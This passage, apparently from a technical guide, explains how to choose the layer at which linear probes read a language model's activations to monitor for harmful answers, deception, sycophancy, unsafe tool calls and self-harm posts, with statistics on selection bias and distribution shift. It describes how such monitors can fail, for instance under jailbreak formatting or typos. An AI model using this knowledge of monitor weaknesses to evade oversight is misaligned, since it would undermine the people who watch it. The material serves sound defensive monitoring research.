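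Standardising matters because the residual stream is a running sum, and its vectors tend to get longer with depth. Suppose the vectors at layer B are those at layer A multiplied by ten. A probe at B gets the same scores with weights a tenth of the size, so a penalty on squared weights is a hundred times smaller. The probe at B can therefore fit its training data more closely, even though both layers hold the same information. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros used unscaled activations with one penalty setting throughout, as did Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *TRACE*, a system that detects harmful answers as a model writes them. This may have given later layers an advantage, although Garg and colleagues still chose layer 14 of 32 on Llama-3.1-8B.

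Grouping affects both the scores and the error bars. Bajwa and Poesio's deception data consist of pairs in which the same fact follows an instruction to be honest or to be deceptive, so they kept their folds "pair-aware". The duplication is less obvious in *PRISM*, by Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), who predicted whether a model would propose an unsafe tool call, which is an instruction to outside software such as a database. To compare layers, they used 16 scenarios in five languages and sampled 32 responses to each prompt, or 2,560 responses per model. But their probe reads the last token of the prompt, before the response begins, so all 32 responses to a prompt have the same activation vector. That leaves 80 distinct vectors, which come from only 11 families of related scenarios. Error bars that treated the responses as independent could be more than five times too narrow, so Bonás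 and colleagues resampled whole families instead.

The score used to compare layers also has to suit the data. In the same study, about 12% of responses from Ministral-3-8B were unsafe, so a rule that never flags anything would be 87.6% accurate. The probe at the chosen layer was only 83.2% accurate. Choosing by accuracy would therefore have favoured layers where the probe rarely flagged anything. Bonás and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsafe responses and the share of safe responses that the probe classifies correctly. A rule that never flags anything scores 50% on this measure. AUROC avoids the same problem, but recall at a low false positive rate is often too noisy to separate neighbouring layers.

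### Which layers recent studies chose

Two more examples come from 70-billion-parameter models. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes probes that detect harmful requests written in cipher. Bajwa and Poesio also give the layer of a deception probe published in 2025 by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The table shows layer numbers as published.

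| Study | What the probe detects | How the layer was selected | Read layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Harmful answers | Highest five-fold accuracy on WildGuard, a safety dataset; ties to the earlier layer | 20 on Qwen3-8B, 14 of 32 on Llama-3.1-8B, 34 on InternLM3-8B |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Deception, high stakes, sycophancy | Earliest layer with the highest pair-aware five-fold AUROC | 12, 20 and 19 of 32 on Llama-3.1-8B |
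| Bonás and colleagues | Unsafe tool calls | Highest balanced accuracy on separate scenarios; ties to the earlier layer | 18 of 32 on Qwen3.5-9B, 21 of 34 on Ministral-3-8B, 26 of 32 on Llama-3.1-8B (counting from 0) |
| Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros | Posts about self-harm | Highest five-fold AUROC | Last or next to last on four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters |
| McKenzie and colleagues | High-stakes conversations | Five-fold accuracy on synthetic training data | 31 of 80 on Llama-3.3-70B |
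| Apollo Research | Deception | Sweep with a trained probe of the logistic-regression type | 22 of 80 on Llama-3.3-70B |
| *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* | Harmful requests in cipher | Highest score in a comparison of layers | 32 of 80 on Llama-3.1-70B |

The chosen layers range from about a quarter of the way through the network to the end. On Llama-3.1-8B alone, three teams chose five different layers between the 12th and the 27th. The teams were looking for different things at different tokens, so their results don't contradict each other, but they offer little guidance to someone building a new probe.

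Relative depth doesn't carry over reliably either. Bajwa and Poesio trained their high-stakes probe on a subset of McKenzie and colleagues' data and chose a layer 62.5% of the way through an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 39% for the 70-billion-parameter one. They suggest that a larger model may represent the stakes earlier. But the two sweeps also used different probes and scores, and Bajwa and Poesio left out the formatting tokens, which had made up 53% of the tokens in a training example, so the comparison can't separate the effect of model size from the effects of these other differences.

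A sweep also can't find a peak outside the layers it covers. TRACE needs a second layer four above the one it reads, so Garg and colleagues left the last four layers out of their sweep. They therefore could not have seen a peak at the end of the network. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros found that accuracy on self-harm posts peaked at or near the last layer. They report the peak at 93% to 97% of depth, although the best layers in their results table are at 96% to 100%. Their evidence comes from small models and isolated posts rather than conversations with a chatbot, so it supports including the last layers in a sweep but not choosing them by default.

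### Why the curve is often flat near its top

In many sweeps, the score rises through the early layers and then changes very little over a wide range. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* reports that most middle layers worked about equally well and that performance fell only at the very start and end of the network. Layer 32 was slightly better than the rest, but any nearby layer gave similar results. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 after an earlier cross-validation run and kept it even though their published curve peaks at layer 30, which probably made little difference.

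Garg and colleagues tested their choice of layers by repeating the sweep for Qwen and Llama with longer responses and three different random splits into folds. On both WildGuard and a second dataset, their chosen layers were within 0.25 percentage points of the best average. For WildGuard, that is roughly 15 to 20 responses out of 6,000 to 8,000. If the ± figures they give for the original sweep are standard deviations across the five folds, the standard error of each average was about 0.3 points for Qwen and 0.4 for Llama, so a lead of 0.25 points could easily be due to chance.

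A flat top is what the structure of the residual stream would lead one to expect. Suppose that a probe with weights w separates the classes well at layer ℓ. One layer later, the same weights give the score

w·h(ℓ+1) = w·h(ℓ) + w·u(ℓ+1)

where u(ℓ+1) is what the new layer added. Unless that addition happens to cancel the difference between harmful and harmless conversations along w, the old probe still works. The sweep then trains a fresh probe at the new layer, which can do at least as well on the training data, apart from the effect of the penalty.

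The probe's direction can therefore rotate gradually across layers while its score stays the same. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros measured this rotation using difference-of-means directions. The average cosine similarity was 0.76 to 0.92 between adjacent layers, depending on the model and dataset, but only 0.14 to 0.38 between the first and last thirds of the network. Two layers can be equally good places to read from even though weights trained at one would be nearly useless at the other, so anyone who moves a probe to another layer has to retrain it.

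Easy data can also make many layers score almost the same. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe had an AUROC of at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and 1.000 at layers 12 and 13. They chose layer 12 because their rule picks the earliest layer with the best score. All ten layers rank nearly every pair of deceptive and non-deceptive examples correctly, so the differences between them depend on a handful of examples, and the data can't show which layer would do best on harder cases.

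This weakens one of their conclusions. They argue that more complex behaviours are easiest to read at later layers, because the sweep picked layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes. A rule that picked the latest layer within 0.004 of the best score would have chosen layer 20 or later for deception. They may still be right, since the deception curve reached its ceiling by layer 11. But the layer where a curve levels off would be better evidence than the layer where it peaks by a tiny margin.

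For the same reason, the number of the best-scoring layer is weak evidence of where a model "stores" harmfulness. Reporting the whole plateau is more informative, for example "layers 14 to 23 were within one standard error of the best".

Overlapping error bars don't prove that two layers are equally good, because both are tested on the same examples. Suppose two probes each get 95% of 500 conversations right and disagree on ten of them. The standard error of the difference between their accuracies is then √10 / 500, or about 0.6 points, compared with about 1.4 points if their errors were independent. Comparing the layers example by example can therefore detect a difference that you would miss using separate error bars.

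### How picking the winner inflates its score

A score from cross-validation is an estimate, and the highest of many estimates tends to be one that luck has pushed upwards. Take an invented model with 32 layers, where a probe at any layer would be right on 95% of conversations in the long run. On a test set of 500 conversations, the standard error of each layer's accuracy is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 500) = 0.0097

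or about 1 percentage point. The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. If the layers' estimates were independent, the winner would therefore score about 95 + 2.07 × 0.97 = 97.0%. A team that reported this figure would be claiming an error rate of 3% when the true rate is 5%.

Trying more options makes this worse. If the team also compared three pooling rules and four penalty strengths, it would be choosing from 384 combinations, and the same calculation gives an excess of almost 3 points. This is the main reason to fix everything but the layer before the sweep.

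In practice, the excess from choosing a layer is smaller because the layers' estimates are strongly correlated. The probes share the same training and test conversations, and neighbouring layers have similar activations, so a conversation that is hard at layer 15 is usually hard at layer 16 too. In a simple model of this, every pair of layers has the same correlation ρ:

estimate(ℓ) = truth + SE × (√ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × Z(ℓ))

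SE is the standard error, Z is luck that all layers share, and Z(ℓ) is luck peculiar to layer ℓ. A test set that happens to be easy raises every score by the same amount and has no effect on which layer wins. Only the separate luck can produce a false winner, so the expected excess becomes

2.07 × SE × √(1 − ρ)

In the example, the excess falls from 2.0 points when ρ is 0 to 1.4 points at 0.5, 0.6 at 0.9 and 0.2 at 0.99. The winner's score still includes the error that the layers share, and it still has an ordinary standard error of about 1 point.

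In a real network, neighbouring layers are more correlated with each other than distant layers are. A team can measure these correlations directly by recording whether the probe at each layer got each test conversation right, then correlating the results between layers.

The winning layer's score is most inflated when all layers are equally good. If one layer is much better than the rest, it wins almost every time without luck. When the curve is flat, picking the "wrong" layer does little harm because the alternatives are about as good. Quoting the winner's score is the more serious error, because that score is too high.

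### Correcting for the choice

The simplest remedy is to measure the chosen layer again on fresh data. Bonás and colleagues divided their scenarios into four groups, with no scenario family appearing in more than one, and used one group each to train the probes, choose the layer, set the strength of a later intervention and run the final test. They also warn that the confidence interval around each layer's score does not account for picking the best of many layers. Fresh data become less useful if a team keeps reusing them. Bonás and colleagues note that their final scenarios had appeared in earlier screening, so they were not completely new.

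Using separate data to choose the layer doesn't help much if the data contain too few harmful examples. In the data used to choose Qwen3.5-9B's layer, only two of the 2,560 responses were unsafe, and both came from one scenario family. At layer 18, the probe caught both and correctly passed 93.8% of the rest, which gave a balanced accuracy of 96.9%. If the two responses had equal weight, missing one would have cut the score to about 72%.

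Resampling can't supply the missing evidence. Each resample draws 11 families with replacement, so it has a (10/11)¹¹, or about 35%, chance of missing any particular family. In the analysis, 3,491 of the 10,000 resamples contained no unsafe responses, so their balanced accuracy was undefined. Bonás and colleagues say that even narrow intervals from the remaining resamples provide limited evidence for the choice.

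Nested cross-validation is an alternative when data are too scarce to set a separate test set aside. It has two loops:

- The outer loop holds out one fold at a time.
- The inner loop runs the entire sweep on the other folds, including its own cross-validation and the selection rule. The engineer then trains a probe at the layer it gives and scores that probe on the fold held out by the outer loop.

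The average of the outer scores estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer, because each outer fold is held out from the layer choice it is used to test. With 32 layers and five folds in each loop, this takes about 800 probe fits instead of 160, which is practical for linear probes. The layer to read in deployment then comes from one more sweep on all the data.

The five outer runs may well choose different layers. If they choose layers 13, 14, 17, 19 and 20 and all score about the same, the curve is flat and any of those layers will do. If the scores also vary widely, the team needs more data before it can say much about either the layer or the probe. The outer folds come from the same datasets as the training data, so nested cross-validation doesn't protect against distribution shift. If each outer fold holds out a whole source, nested cross-validation becomes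 a leave-one-source-out test of the full procedure.

A one-standard-error rule addresses the unstable choice of layer, not the inflated score. The team subtracts one standard error from the best average score, treats every layer above that cutoff as equally good, and chooses among them by a preference it wrote down beforehand. In this invented sweep of a 32-layer model, the standard error is 0.004, so the cutoff is 0.965.

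| Layer | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.921 | 0.958 | 0.966 | 0.968 | 0.969 | 0.961 | 0.948 |

Layers 16, 20 and 24 qualify. Taking the maximum would give layer 24, taking the earliest would give layer 16, and taking the middle of the plateau would give layer 20.

Statisticians usually use this rule to pick the simplest model that is about as good as the best. Bonás and colleagues used it similarly to set the strength of their intervention, taking the weakest setting within one standard error of the best. Layers have no natural order from simple to complex. An earlier layer makes the score available slightly sooner, but it sits at the edge of the plateau, where a small change in the data could move it off. Hewitt and Liang's results also suggest that very early layers make it easier for a probe to recognise individual words. The middle of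 the plateau is a sensible default when nothing else favours one end.

The rule requires a standard error, but published sweeps often give the standard deviation across folds instead. Dividing that by the square root of the number of folds gives a rough standard error, which tends to be too small because the folds' training sets overlap. For example, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros give Gemma-3-4B's best AUROC on one dataset as 0.817, with a standard deviation of 0.050 over five folds. The standard error is then about 0.022, so any layer with an average AUROC above about 0.795 would qualify.

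Even under this rule, the chosen layer's score comes from data used to choose it. That score will usually be less inflated than the maximum, but the score to report is still the one from fresh data or the outer loop.

### What the best layer still gets wrong

Reading a probe's mistakes shows whether another layer is likely to help. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros read the mistakes made at each model's best layer. They used 200 social media posts about self-harm and 200 without sensitive content, all from the X-Sensitive dataset. The best AUROC ranged from 0.703 on the smallest model to 0.817 on the largest.

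The posts the probes missed mostly used figurative language, mentioned self-harm in legal or news contexts, or referred to popular culture. The false alarms were mainly mental health advocacy, posts that began with a content warning, and descriptions of someone else's crisis. These posts use the vocabulary of an emergency, but the writers aren't expressing their own distress.

Some of these errors come from the definition of the label. A monitor meant to find people in danger doesn't need to flag a news report about self-harm, so a "miss" on such a post may be correct. Changing the layer can't fix a mismatch between the label and the monitor's purpose. The false alarms are more ordinary errors, consistent with a probe that relies on alarming words, although a list of errors can't prove that this is the cause. Advocacy posts and third-person accounts would make good hard negatives for the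 next round of training.

Changing the dataset affected AUROC much more than moving between neighbouring layers probably would. On a second collection of 600 posts, the best AUROC was 0.14 to 0.22 higher for the same four models, while the best layer moved by at most one. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros attribute the difference to cleaner labels and less figurative language. The higher scores therefore don't mean that the probes were better at recognising the difficult posts in X-Sensitive.

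It helps to make the same list of errors at two or three layers spread across the plateau. If the probes all fail on the same conversations, the team should check the labels and training examples before trying more layers. If they fail on different conversations, the layers hold different information about those conversations, and the team should compare the layers on less familiar data before choosing one.

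## Choosing a layer that holds up on unfamiliar data

Two layers can tie on held-out data and still perform very differently on data from a new source. In the earlier simplified model, the average harmful and harmless activations in source s differ by v + e(s), where v is common to all sources and e(s) is peculiar to one. A class-means probe trained only on source 1 has the direction w = v + e(1). The gap between its average scores for harmful and harmless examples is

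- |v|² + |e|² on source 1
- |v|² on a new source

As an invented example, suppose that |v|² is 3 and |e|² is 1 at layer A, while |v|² is 1 and |e|² is 3 at layer B. Both layers have a gap of 4 on held-out examples from source 1, so an ordinary sweep would rate them equally if their scores are equally spread out. On the new source, the gap is 3 at layer A and 1 at layer B.

A sweep can even select a layer because a shortcut is easy to read there. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) describes probes for implied harm in written instructions to robots. When the search could use any layer, it selected the input end of both robot models, where AUROC was 0.96 to 1.00. For one model, it selected the token embeddings in four of five folds. An embedding reflects only its own word, so vocabulary alone must have separated most of these instructions. Setting a minimum layer prevents that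 choice, but it doesn't show which remaining layers will work on new data.

### What ProbeDrift measured

The most detailed evidence on layer choice under distribution shift comes from probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct, not whether a conversation is harmful. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 of these correctness probes using a testing framework called ProbeDrift. Their main probe is a small neural network that reads the mean activation over the answer's tokens.

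ProbeDrift keeps the test data fixed and makes the training data progressively less like it. Every probe gets 1,800 training examples. For a test on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the five levels are:

1. In distribution: other examples from TriviaQA.
2. Leave one out: 200 examples from each of nine other datasets, which cover both question answering and summarisation.
3. One dataset, same task: medical questions from MedQUAD.
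4. Several datasets, different task: 600 examples from each of three summarisation datasets.
5. One dataset, different task: summaries of chats from SamSum.

The score is the prediction-rejection ratio. The evaluator discards answers one at a time, starting with those the probe rates as least reliable, and tracks the average quality of the answers that remain. The area under this curve is then compared with the areas for random and perfect ordering:

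ratio = (area for the probe − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order)

A ratio of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value means the probe tends to discard good answers first. In an invented example, a probe discards two correct and two incorrect answers in the order incorrect, correct, incorrect, correct. The average quality of the remaining answers before each discard is 0.50, 0.67, 0.50 and 1.00, for a mean of 0.67. A perfect order gives a mean of 0.79 and a random one 0.50, so the ratio is 0.57. The AUROC for the same ranking is 0.75.

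The table shows average ratios on three datasets with short answers.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, middle layer | Llama-3.1-8B, last layer | Gemma-2-9B, middle layer | Gemma-2-9B, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Leave one out | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
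| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

On Gemma, the two layers performed almost equally until the shift became larger than leaving one dataset out of training. The levels of shift also aren't strictly ordered by difficulty. The middle-layer probes did better after training on several summarisation datasets than on a single question-answering dataset, so variety in the training data may matter as much as using the right task.

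Stacey and colleagues also compared the layers on a smaller set of three datasets, one of which has long answers. Averaged over both models, the middle layer scored 0.58 in distribution, 0.29 with a dataset left out and 0.25 after training on a different task. The last layer scored 0.52, 0.17 and −0.05. The middle layer's lead grew from 0.06 on familiar data to 0.12 and then 0.30. With four times as much training data, the middle layer still led on Llama, scoring 0.40 to the last layer's 0.22 with a dataset left out.

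Choosing the middle layer reduced the drop in performance, but under every shift the probes still scored below a baseline that needs no training, the probability the model gave to its own answer. That baseline scored 0.57 on Llama and 0.64 on Gemma in the short-answer tests.

### How far the middle-layer advantage extends

Stacey and colleagues repeated the comparison on six models. The next table shows the ratios with one dataset left out, at the middle layer, the layer eight before it, the layer eight after it, and the last layer. "Instruct" marks models trained further to follow instructions.

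| Model | Eight before | Middle | Eight after | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

These results are stronger evidence for avoiding the early layers and the last layer than for choosing the exact middle. On average, the layer eight places after the middle did slightly better than the middle layer. On Qwen it did much better, and even the last layer beat the middle one.

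A monitor normally reads a model trained to follow instructions, so the two Instruct models are the most relevant. The middle layer scored only 0.04 higher than the last layer on one of them, and 0.13 lower on the other. Two models are too few to show that instruction training reduces the advantage of middle layers, but these results are a reason not to assume that a middle layer will do better in a chatbot.

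An ordinary sweep would have chosen a good layer in all six models, a better result than the two-layer comparison suggests. In each model, the layer that scored highest in-distribution was within 0.03 of the best layer's score when a dataset was left out. The sweep would have worked because the in-distribution curves still had a visible peak. It is riskier for harm probes trained on easy data, because their curves may have hardly any peak.

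Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since each figure comes from one random seed. When Stacey and colleagues repeated the middle-layer test on Llama with five seeds, the leave-one-out average was 0.31 (standard deviation 0.03), compared with 0.36 in the single run. The gap between the middle and last layers looks less likely to be chance. On the science dataset SciQ alone, the five-seed average was 0.51 for the middle layer (standard deviation 0.07) and 0.08 for the last layer (standard deviation 0.12).

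Almost all of the leave-one-out advantage comes from datasets whose answers average about two words. On PubmedQA, whose answers average 37 words, every layer's average score across Llama and Gemma was below zero. The automatic measure of correctness may partly explain this, because on Llama the middle-layer score for PubmedQA rose from 0.04 to 0.32 when a language model judged the answers instead. Either way, these experiments provide little evidence about which layer works best over a long conversation.

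### Layer comparisons for harmful content

Few studies compare layers for harmful-content probes on unfamiliar data. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to repeating the ProbeDrift comparison. The researchers trained 55 linear probes at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, one for each category of harm, such as employment scams or weapons. They trained each probe on only ten harmful prompts and ten harmless ones from Alpaca. They then ran all 55 on 100 HarmBench requests and 100 school maths problems, and took the highest score for each prompt.

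Accuracy on held-out examples was high at nearly every layer. On HarmBench, the unfamiliar data, it was high in the middle layers and fell at both ends of the network, where the probes tended to classify harmful requests as safe. The five best layers on HarmBench were 11, 12, 16, 19 and 24 out of 32. This agrees with ProbeDrift, but the result depends on which activations the probes read. These probes read the output of each layer's attention part, before it joins the residual stream. Probes on the residual stream detected few of the harmful requests in HarmBench at most layers, and performed best at somewhat earlier layers.

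On Qwen2-7B, HarmBench accuracy was much lower overall, and the five layers chosen on unfamiliar data included layer 2. The maths problems are also very easy negatives because they look nothing like harmful requests. Shah and colleagues found that even at the better Llama layers, the probes gave high scores to unrelated words. For example, the weapons probe at layer 16 gave some of its highest scores to "the" and "Halifax".

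In Wang and colleagues' tests, described earlier, the last layer did best on the same Llama model, but the middle layer did best on Gemma and Qwen. Their probes read the last token's residual stream and were trained on different data, so any of these differences could explain why the two studies' results differ.

In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues tested a milder kind of shift, in which the harmful prompts stay the same but the wording around them changes. They trained a probe at each layer on 1,000 sexual prompts and 1,000 descriptions of home scenes. On held-out prompts, detection was strong at every layer of Qwen3-4B, but no layer was reliable under every change in wording. A prefix that presented the request as fiction left detection high in early layers but low in the final ones, while added endings lowered detection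 mostly in the middle layers.

The strong result at layer 1 may partly reflect the data. The harmful prompts came from a pipeline that described explicit images from the web, and an OpenAI model wrote the harmless ones. Liu and colleagues matched the two sets in structure, but their styles could still differ. The early layers' resistance to prefixes may arise because the probes read the last token, and an early layer may not yet have moved much information there from the start of the prompt. That would make early layers useful against prefixes, but it would not show that they recognise harm better.

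None of these three comparisons gives each layer's recall on the unfamiliar data at a fixed false positive rate, so a layer's low detection rate may partly be due to a badly placed threshold. The studies therefore don't establish which layer a monitor should read.

### The case for late layers

Much of the evidence for late layers comes from test data that resembles the training data. The self-harm probes that performed best at or near the last layer were tested on held-out posts from the same datasets they were trained on. *NeuroBreak* (2025) reports that harm-probe accuracy rose from 76% in shallow layers to 93% in later ones, but the 400 test prompts came from the same benchmark as the training data. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes probes that read only the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B and lists this as a limitation.

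Two studies use late layers on unfamiliar datasets. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, read layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B, the last layer counting from 0. To justify this choice, they cite Fomin's earlier work for the claim that late Llama layers are competitive under distribution shift. They trained five probe designs on 29 datasets, and AUROC fell from 0.998 in ordinary cross-validation to between 0.81 and 0.92 with one dataset left out. That drop is much smaller than the last layer's collapse in ProbeDrift, perhaps because the training data were so varied.

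David and Fomin also tested whether the benefit of appending a classification instruction depended on the layer. On Gemma, the instruction raised AUROC by 3.1 points at layer 40 and 3.2 at layer 47, both late layers. This is only weak evidence that the choice of layer doesn't matter, because the detection scores themselves could still differ and the comparison includes no middle layer.

In image models, late layers can do worse than intermediate ones on unfamiliar data. For *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on 11 image datasets at every layer of a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image instead of words. As the datasets became less like the model's original training data, accuracy at the deeper layers fell further behind accuracy at the intermediate ones. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on each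 dataset, the last layers performed best. They attribute the final layers' weaker performance to distribution shift.

But by "shift", Odonnat and colleagues mean the difference between the *model's* training data and the data for the new task, and they trained and tested each classifier on the same dataset. A monitor also has to handle differences between the *probe's* training data and live traffic, which can be large even when the model has seen plenty of similar text. They also had no direct measure of shift. They ordered the datasets by the model's accuracy after fine-tuning, so a dataset that is simply harder could look more shifted.

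Their results also suggest that it is worth testing different points within a layer. On images with speckle noise, the best classifier reading the middle of the MLP, just after its nonlinear step, reached 63.4%, against 59.8% for the best one reading a layer's output. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, the same point did worse than the layer's output (85.3% against 92.1%). In Shah and colleagues' language-model experiments, average accuracy on unfamiliar data was 0.65 for attention outputs and 0.60 for the residual stream, although the two had almost the same held-out scores. Testing only layer outputs would miss these alternatives, but each extra option also raises the chance of picking one that scored well by luck.

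### Why depth might matter

Early layers probably transfer badly because they make words and topics easier to read than harmful intent. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that a probe at layer 16 separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.933, while a probe at layer 8 had an AUROC of only 0.643. But the layer 8 probe separated two collections of *harmless* prompts with an AUROC of 0.866, so it was largely a topic detector. A team can check any layer this way by measuring how well the finished harm probe separates two harmless sources. A high AUROC means that the sources will need different thresholds.

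The usual explanation for the last layers' weakness is that they specialise, so details of the expected reply may replace more general information about the request. The last layers' poor results in ProbeDrift fit this explanation, but neither ProbeDrift nor the vision study tests it directly.

A probe can fail on unfamiliar data even when the activations still contain the information it needs. Stacey and colleagues found that simple probes still worked at layer 16 of Llama when they trained and tested them on each dataset separately, but the relationship between the activations and the correct label changed between datasets. In the simplified model, each dataset has a usable direction, but the shared part is too small. Layer 16 is in the middle of that network, so this problem isn't confined to the late layers.

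Harm signals may also peak at different layers for different kinds of request. In a December post, Hoffend (2025) measured the distance between Llama-3.1-70B's activations on harmful prompts and on related harmless prompts, after subtracting the effect of a harmless paraphrase. For plainly worded harmful requests, the distance peaked at layers 75 to 77 of 80 and then fell by 6% to 13%. For jailbreaks, it peaked at layer 66 and then fell by 51%.

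One interpretation is that the model detects the harm in a jailbreak but later processing overrides it. Hoffend cautions that the jailbreaks' unusual format, which included role-play and fake system tags, could produce the same pattern, and the experiment had no harmless prompts in that format to rule this out. The results also come from one model, and no experiment tested whether changing the activations affected its behaviour. These results are a reason to include jailbreaks, and harmless prompts that look like them, in any comparison of late layers.

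Some shifts affect all layers about equally. David and colleagues found that a typo rotated the activation at the affected token by 43° to 56° on average in three models, with no consistent trend across layers. The effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. For a probe that reads a single token, reading a token farther from the typo is therefore more promising than switching layers.

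### Ranking layers by sources left out

Since no fixed depth is safe, the selection itself has to include unfamiliar data. The revised rule changes what the sweep measures:

1. Run a leave-one-source-out test at every candidate layer, leaving out closely related sources together.
2. At each layer, set the threshold on harmless examples that resemble live traffic, using the false positive rate planned for the monitor. Keep these examples out of training.
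3. Record recall on the harmful examples of each left-out source, and the false positive rate on its harmless ones.
4. Rank the layers by average recall across sources, or by recall on the worst source if the monitor can't afford a large blind spot.

Recall at the planned false positive rate can fall sharply while AUROC hardly changes. When David and colleagues added about three common typing errors per message, AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.993, but recall at a 1% false positive rate dropped from 97.4% to 85.4%. Two layers that differed by this much would look almost identical in an AUROC sweep.

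The false positive rate on the left-out source also needs checking, because thresholds may not transfer between sources. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a threshold that blocked 1% of a general instruction dataset blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark. A layer can seem to have excellent recall on a new source only because its probe gives everything from that source a high score. Such a layer should be rejected or compared again at a stricter threshold.

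The following invented example compares three layers of a 32-layer model on five sources. Pooled AUROC comes from ordinary cross-validation on all the data. The other columns give recall on each left-out source at a 1% false positive rate. We assume the false positive rates on the left-out sources are acceptable.

| Layer | Pooled AUROC | A | B | C | D | E | Average recall | Worst recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
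| 12 | 0.981 | 50% | 46% | 41% | 34% | 29% | 40% | 29% |
| 18 | 0.990 | 71% | 64% | 58% | 49% | 33% | 55% | 33% |
| 30 | 0.994 | 88% | 79% | 56% | 21% | 6% | 50% | 6% |

Layer 30 has the best pooled AUROC. Both versions of the new rule select layer 18 instead, because layer 30 does very well on two sources but misses nearly all the harmful content in source E.

But five sources are too few to be sure of the average. Layer 18's advantage over layer 30 is −17, −15, +2, +28 and +27 points on the five sources. The mean is 5 points and the standard deviation is about 22, so the standard error is

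22 / √5 ≈ 10 points

A lead of 5 points could easily be due to the particular sources the team happened to collect. Without source D, layer 30 would have the higher average, at 57.3% against 56.5%. If the mean and spread stayed the same, the team would need about 76 sources for the lead to be twice its standard error. More examples from the same five sources would make each recall figure more precise but do little to reduce this uncertainty.

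The same data show much more clearly that layer 12 is a poor choice. Layer 18 beats it on every source, by 15 points on average, with a standard error of about 3. With only a few sources, we can therefore rule out a consistently poor layer even when we can't rank two layers with different strengths.

Real results vary just as much between sources. Stacey and colleagues' leave-one-out scores for the middle layer of Llama ranged from −0.03 on one summarisation dataset to 0.57 on SciQ. David and colleagues found that the choice of left-out dataset accounted for most of the variation between their test folds. The result for each source is therefore worth publishing along with the average.

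Recall on the worst source is noisy for a different reason. It depends on a single source, and it can only stay the same or fall as the team adds more. In the example, though, layer 18 has 33% recall on source E, against 6% for the other layer. If E contains 100 harmful examples, sampling chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The team still can't be sure how much live traffic will resemble E. If missing that kind of request would be serious, layer 18 is the better choice despite the uncertain average.

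The threshold also adds noise. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, each fold had only 40 to 47 harmless examples for setting a threshold at a 1% false positive rate, so the threshold sat just above the highest-scoring one. With 2,000 harmless examples, about 20 would score above the threshold, and a single odd example would move it much less.

Sources used to choose the layer can't give an unbiased estimate of how that layer will perform on new data. Bajwa and Poesio kept their evaluation sets independent by choosing layers on training data alone, but this meant they had no information about shift when choosing. A team with enough sources can reserve one or two for the final test. With fewer, it can use nested cross-validation with whole sources as the folds in both loops. For eight sources and 32 layers, this takes roughly 1,200 probe fits, including the final selection on all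 eight sources. The total is this low because a probe trained without sources A and B can be reused whether A or B is the test source.

A team with only two or three sources should give little weight to how the layers rank on them. It can reasonably start with a layer between the middle and about three-quarters of the way through the network, provided that layer's held-out score is close to the best. ProbeDrift's averages support that range, and most of Shah and colleagues' best Llama layers lie in or near it. The evidence from harm probes is limited, so the team should reconsider its choice if the layer does badly on even one new source.

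## Reading several layers instead of one

A team that can't tell which of several layers will remain reliable on live traffic can use a probe that combines several layers, or all of them, with very little extra computation. Researchers at Anthropic trained a probe that reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, while Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini read a single middle layer.

### Ways to combine layers

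Concatenation joins the vectors from K layers end to end and trains one linear probe on the result. Its score is

s = w(1)·h(1) + w(2)·h(2) + … + w(K)·h(K) + b

where h(k) is the vector from the k-th layer that the probe reads and w(k) is that layer's own list of weights.

Averaging trains a separate probe at each layer and takes the mean of their outputs:

p = [p(1) + p(2) + … + p(K)] / K

A third method also trains a separate probe at each layer, but then learns how much weight to give each one. If s(k) is the score from layer k's probe, a small regression finds the weights a(k) and the bias c in

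s = a(1)s(1) + a(2)s(2) + … + a(K)s(K) + c

This regression needs conversations that the separate probes didn't train on. Otherwise it gives too much weight to the layers that overfitted most. A more compact version mixes the vectors first and scores the mixture with a single direction:

s = w·[a(1)h(1) + a(2)h(2) + … + a(K)h(K)] + b

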